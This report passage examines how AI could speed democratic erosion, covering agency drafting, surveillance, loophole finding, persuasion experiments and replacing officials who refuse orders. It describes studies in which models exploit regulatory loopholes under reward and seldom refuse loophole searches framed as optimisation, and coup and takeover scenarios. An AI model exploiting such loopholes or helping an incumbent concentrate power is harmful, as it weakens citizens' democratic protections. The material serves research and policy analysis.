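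The law limits how much review an agency can skip. Courts strike down rules that lack adequate reasons. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency must be able to explain how it chose, prompted and checked its model, and that officials who simply approve the output would probably break the law. Both work for a group that opposes the administration's approach, but DOGE's former general counsel agrees that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI.

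### AI in legislatures and monitoring

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help draft laws with AI, track their effects and suggest amendments. Officials predicted that it would cut the time lawmaking takes by up to 70 percent. The country is a poor test of how AI would affect democratic lawmaking, because its partly elected national council can advise on bills but can't block them.

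AI seems to have added work for some of the people who check bills in the US Congress. Congressional staff and outside groups now send AI-written drafts to the House's own legal drafters. Someone who has advised that office said its lawyers spend more time repairing these drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. This is one person's estimate, not a measurement, but it points to work that DOGE's slides mostly left out. A user can produce a draft in minutes and leave a specialist to find its errors. Gizmodo reports that requests to the office were up 72 percent in 2025 compared with two years earlier, though AI may not account for all of the rise.

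AI has probably changed monitoring more than legal drafting, because a government can watch people without having to defend a text in court. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese policing platform that combines data on residents. Citing earlier research, it describes a dramatic fall in the labour that surveillance requires, but its own comparison is qualitative and doesn't count hours or staff. It finds features that enable repression, such as pooled government data and human checks that users ignore, under both democratic and autocratic governments. A democracy may therefore build much of this surveillance capacity for ordinary policing, and a later incumbent who erodes democracy wouldn't have to spend time building it.

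The Transportation Department already uses AI to search for links between research grant recipients and Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*. Officials could use similar searches to check job applicants for loyalty, but the department's AI adviser did not describe any such use, and he gave no figures for time saved.

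Agencies are also buying AI to redact records that the public requests. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, names the border agency and the Interior and Justice departments among those adopting it. Faster redaction could get documents to journalists sooner, or it could let agencies withhold more with less effort. DOGE's slides for HUD became public through a public records request.

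## How much time AI could save

Faster work can shorten democratic erosion by at most the share of time spent on work. Three cases have enough dates to roughly estimate that share: El Salvador from June 2019, when Nayib Bukele took office, to July 2025, when his party allowed indefinite re-election; Poland under Law and Justice from 2015 to 2023; and the United States since January 2025. These estimates are this report's own, and someone else could reasonably divide the same months differently.

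### Waiting and working in three countries

El Salvador's path took 74 months. Bukele waited 23 months for a new legislature. His party could then pass amendments, but the intervening-election rule kept them from taking effect until the next legislature met in May 2024, 36 months later. The calendar doesn't explain the last 15 months. Workload probably doesn't either, since the party had the votes and Bukele had received a draft revision of the constitution in 2021. The 36 months count as waiting only if he wanted the amendment sooner, and he may not have, because his new judges had already let him run again. If the path ends with their ruling in September 2021, it took 27 months, including the 23 months spent waiting for the new legislature.

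The Polish estimate covers the 51 months from the October 2015 election to January 2020, when the Sejm overrode the Senate and passed the law on disciplining judges. Law and Justice needed about 21 months to get a Constitutional Tribunal it could use, mostly spent waiting for earlier judges' terms to end, and the Senate later delayed it by another month. The party took five months to revise the court bills that President Duda vetoed. The other 24 months have no single explanation, though for much of that time the party was fighting the EU over the Supreme Court's retirement age. It governed for 45 more months after January 2020 but lacked the votes to amend the constitution, and working faster would not have gained it those votes.

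In the United States, most of Trump's measures went ahead side by side, so there is no single path to measure. He could sign an order or dismiss an official in a day, so AI could save almost no time on those steps. His takeover of the independent agencies took 15 months in the courts, whose pace his lawyers did not control. The civil-service rule has the most complete dates. It took 504 days, or about 16.5 months, from the first order to the memorandum of June 2026. The comment period and the delay before the rule took effect took 76 of those days. Drafting the proposal, dealing with the comments and writing agencies' internal policies took up to 367, and another 61 have no clear explanation.

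The savings in the table assume that AI makes work ten times faster. The low figure applies this speedup to half the working time, assuming that bargaining, meetings and official reviews fill the other half and don't speed up. The high figure applies it to all the working time and all the unexplained time.

| Months | El Salvador, 2019–25 | Poland, 2015–20 | US civil-service rule, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
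| Total | 74 | 51 | 16.5 |
| Waiting | 59 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Working | Under 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Unexplained | 15 | 24 | 2 |
| Low saving | About 0 | 2 (4 percent) | 5 (33 percent) |
| High saving | 14 (18 percent) | 26 (51 percent) | 13 (76 percent) |

The high figures for El Salvador and Poland are probably far too high. In El Salvador, the leader paused by choice, and faster drafting would not have shortened the pause. In Poland, better tools would not have made the EU's court sit sooner. The American figures are also somewhat high, because the working time includes a government shutdown and a White House review.

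### Why the saving could be small

If all the work and unexplained delay in El Salvador had taken no time, the path would still have lasted 59 months. Bukele could not have brought forward the February 2021 legislative election by drafting faster.

Saving time also matters more if it moves a step from after an election to before it. Saving two months would have made no difference to Law and Justice, which finished the last dated step almost four years before it lost power. The American saving is more useful to an incumbent. If the work had gone ten times faster, agencies could have started moving employees into the new category between May and December 2025, instead of five months before the midterms at the earliest. But the rule covers about 2 percent of the federal workforce. Life tenure, the election date and the amendment procedure still protect the courts, the vote and the constitution,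 and AI can't shorten those waits if everyone respects them.

### Why AI might remove the waits themselves

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives reasons to think AI would affect more than the work. The report is mostly about military takeovers but also covers democratic erosion. It describes a hypothetical leader with exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. The leader could use this AI to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, win elections by large majorities and replace government employees who might refuse orders.

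Any of these could give an incumbent a bypass. In the invented 60-month example used earlier, an AI system that found one would save 36 months, more than three times the 10.8 months it would save by doing all the paperwork ten times faster.

The argument is a scenario that, according to the paper, depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. The paper also predicts that AI will raise the risk of erosion in ways unrelated to any leader's skill. For instance, job losses could cause turmoil, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies might care less about its citizens' prosperity, as some governments with large oil revenues do. These effects could make erosion more common without making it faster.

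### Finding weaknesses in the law

In 2017 Australians discovered that several members of their parliament were also citizens of other countries. The constitution had barred dual citizens from sitting since 1901, but nobody had traced how the rule interacted with foreign citizenship laws. The deputy prime minister had to leave his seat, the government nearly lost its majority, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses the case to define a type of legal flaw that takes effect as soon as someone notices it, without a lawsuit first, and takes weeks or months to repair. An incumbent could use such a flaw to change who sits in parliament between elections.

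Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI could find flaws of this kind. Lawyers introduced flaws into real statutes through small, plausible changes, such as narrowing a definition so that a safeguard became useless. Six AI models were given the original and altered texts and asked to find the flaw. The best scored 10 percent, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the result is a historical baseline and doesn't show what AI can do now. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because it accepted only one answer per puzzle, while someone attacking a real legal system could use any flaw.

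Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) later had more success with a different method in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes in them. One model read each regulation and proposed plans, a second model simulated and scored the results, and the first model learned from the scores. Each time the first model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against that trick and let it try again. Nobody told it to look for loopholes, yet it rediscovered 61 percent of those the authorities later closed.

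The experiment is weaker evidence about constitutions than it appears from the number. The same model found 54 percent of the loopholes without further training when the researchers took a large number of plans from it, and its original training data may have described some of the loopholes. The regulations came from fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration, and no real official or judge had to accept any of the plans.

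Past incumbents had little trouble finding legal openings. Fidesz and Law and Justice both used some within months of taking office, and Bukele's re-election depended more on a friendly court than on a clever reading of the constitution. AI would probably help most where an incumbent lacks the votes to change the law and faces independent judges who follow the text closely, because those judges might accept a loophole that nobody had noticed before.

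### Winning a large enough majority

A party with a large enough majority can use the fastest ways around a fixed calendar, and a few seats can decide whether it has that majority. Turkey's governing party won 327 seats in 2011, three too few to put an amendment to a referendum on its own, and it didn't get its presidential system until 2017. A tool that shifted a small share of voters could therefore have saved it years.

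AI can persuade people in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold written conversations with an AI system or a human, without telling them which. In three of their four studies, the AI or human argued for one of ten British policy positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points, and AI moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

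AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

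In the fourth study, AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. But when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Two studies published in December 2025 looked more directly at how chatbots influence voters. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (AFP, 2025) reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched the candidate they said they would vote for after talking to a chatbot. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that one of the studies found a short conversation with a chatbot about four times as persuasive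 as a television advertisement from a recent presidential election. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes."

None of these experiments measures what a campaign could achieve. Hackenburg and his colleagues paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and no one argued the other side. If one voter in 25 switches, a party that needs three more points must hold such a conversation with 75 percent of the electorate, or with 30 percent if one in ten switches. The party would also have to reach these voters shortly before they vote, and its rivals could use the same tools. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or only restore it after it has faded.

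Hungary's 2026 election provides evidence from a real campaign, though of a different use of AI. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes generative AI as "omnipresent" in the communication of Fidesz and its allies. One AI-generated video showed a Hungarian soldier's execution while his daughter waited for him at home. In a separate analysis, EDMO found that Fidesz had exploited AI-driven disinformation to a degree not yet seen in any other EU country. Fidesz's opponents still won two-thirds of the seats.

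Hungarian analysts give several reasons why AI didn't save Fidesz from defeat. The think tank Political Capital found that the share of people who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, although Fidesz had built its campaign on that fear. One analyst interviewed by Global Voices (2026) thought the party had started using AI too early and too cheaply, so people recognised the images as manipulation. A commentary in Tech Policy Press adds that Meta's ban on political advertising sharply reduced what Fidesz could promote to voters. The result doesn't settle what chatbots could do, because the party might have lost by more without AI and because videos sent to everyone are not conversations. But it shows that an incumbent with money, a loyal press and heavy use of AI can still lose badly when voters are tired of him.

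Persuasion might work better through chatbots that people already consult, because nobody has to convince them to start using one. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in* (2026) describes American voters who used chatbots to compare candidates before the midterms, especially in local races with little news coverage. ChatGPT told one of them that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. An incumbent who could pressure the company behind a popular chatbot could reach voters who wouldn't use a party's own chatbot. Hackenburg and his co-authors worry that suppliers could also tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

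### Replacing the people who refuse

A required waiting period works only if someone with authority refuses to act before it ends. Forethought points out that government employees can interpret orders narrowly, refuse them or report them, and that a leader could remove this check by replacing them with AI systems loyal to him. It is especially concerned about this happening in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

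AI can't fill an office that the law reserves for a person. Using AI to write James Comey's indictment would not have made Lindsey Halligan's appointment lawful. El Salvador's legislature had less need for someone to write certificates than for an official willing to certify that the gazette had published its amendments. An incumbent still has to put a willing person in each post with legal power, but with AI that person might need far fewer willing subordinates.

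*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) explains how a leader could use a regulator to pursue his opponents without obviously breaking the law. Normally he has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and write consistent justifications, and some of them will object or talk to reporters. If an earlier government has installed an AI system that checks each decision against the rules, his appointees can revise a case until the system passes it. In doing so, they learn what the system passes and what it flags for review.

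The advantage grows quickly with the number of attempts. If each version of a doubtful case has an independent 2 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 10 percent with five versions and 98 percent with two hundred. Human staff might manage five versions, while an AI system could write two hundred in an afternoon.

Peterson's argument rests on a formal model, not data. In the model, clearer rules and better records can catch open violations yet make hidden ones easier, because they make the checks more predictable. Sania and colleagues offer some evidence that weak oversight matters more than clever software. They found that the features that let AI systems enable authoritarian practices, such as gaps in oversight and heavy reliance on automated results, do not necessarily depend on advanced or accurate AI. An incumbent who wants fewer people in a position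 to refuse may therefore not have to wait for better AI.

### More steps at once, and faster opponents

Splitting a single chain of events into work and waiting can understate the effect of AI when the same few people work on many measures. Suppose a government's legal team has ten measures to prepare, and each takes three months of work followed by a required six-month wait. For one measure, working ten times faster cuts the total only from nine months to 6.3. But the team prepares the measures one after another, so without AI it finishes preparing the tenth after 30 months and completes it after 36. With AI, it prepares all ten in three months, the waits largely overlap, and the whole programme is complete after nine months, four times faster, even though each wait still lasts six months.

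Forethought also notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour could let them enforce tax or licensing rules against many more critics before the next election. But a leader who acts in many areas at once loses the protection that comes from moving in small steps.

AI also makes opponents faster, and a fixed date guarantees them time to use that speed. If the Polish Senate's lawyers need 40 days to analyse a long bill, they will miss the 30-day deadline. If they worked ten times faster, they would finish in four days and have 26 left to warn the public. Journalists could use AI to search a stack of new regulations for the few that matter. Faster research by clerks might also have reduced the backlog that Law and Justice used against the Constitutional Tribunal, although judges would still have had to hear each case.

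Persuasion can also help the weaker side. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, capable AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

An incumbent who finds a gap in a constitution may be able to use it the same day, while opponents who find it need a majority to close it. Liu and colleagues suggest using AI to check rules for weaknesses, but in their simulations each new patch pushed the model towards subtler loopholes. The best time for such a check is probably before an incumbent intent on eroding democracy wins a majority, when parties don't yet know who would benefit from a gap.

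### Proposed defences and their weaknesses

Forethought's defences are rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and wide access to the strongest systems so that no small group has a large advantage. The rules most relevant to democratic erosion are that AI systems should follow the law instead of one leader's orders, and that government AI should not serve a party's interests. Developers could write such rules into their contracts with governments and the documents that define how their models behave.

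Much democratic erosion is formally lawful, so a rule that AI must follow the law would not stop it. Such a system might have refused to help remove El Salvador's judges without a hearing, but it would probably have helped Poland's Law and Justice party draft a lower retirement age for judges, which parliament had the power to pass. Once an incumbent captures a constitutional court, that court also decides what the law requires.

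Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how AI should behave when courts and officials disagree about the law. If a system tries to predict what a committee of judges would decide, the committee gains enormous power. If it interprets the text on its own, someone may find a reading the drafters never intended. If it follows the drafters' private intentions, they gain power nobody else can see. The report's most confident advice is to test systems in advance on a very large number of difficult cases.

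A ban on partisan use would cover more, including lawful measures meant to keep a party in power. It is also harder to apply, because a minister's speech defending a policy is ordinary government work even if it wins votes. Forethought observes that some misuse looks like lawful lobbying until someone reviews many sessions together. Forethought therefore proposes keeping records of how people use powerful systems and sharing information with several independent groups, including legislators from all the major parties. Opposition legislators are important because a leader can usually choose reviewers inside his own government.

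Training AI to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to be enough. Liu and colleagues found that models mainly refused openly harmful requests, and rarely refused when the same search for loopholes looked like an ordinary effort to get a better result.

Leaders may remove the protections. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that some leaders would try to seize more power only if they saw an easy opportunity. The point about opportunists is convincing, but contract terms offer little protection if the government can hire another company or run a freely available model. The terms would work best if there were only a few suppliers and they all insisted on the same ones. But having few suppliers also concentrates power, which is why Forethought warns against putting the most advanced AI development into a single project.

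Peterson recommends judging any AI review system partly by how easily a later government could learn to get round it. This could mean limiting how often officials may resubmit a case and sending every failed attempt to an outside auditor. In the example above, a limit of five versions would cut the chance of success from 98 percent to about 10 percent. Keeping the system's criteria secret would make it even harder for officials to learn how to get round it, but would also prevent citizens and courts from checking whether its decisions were fair.
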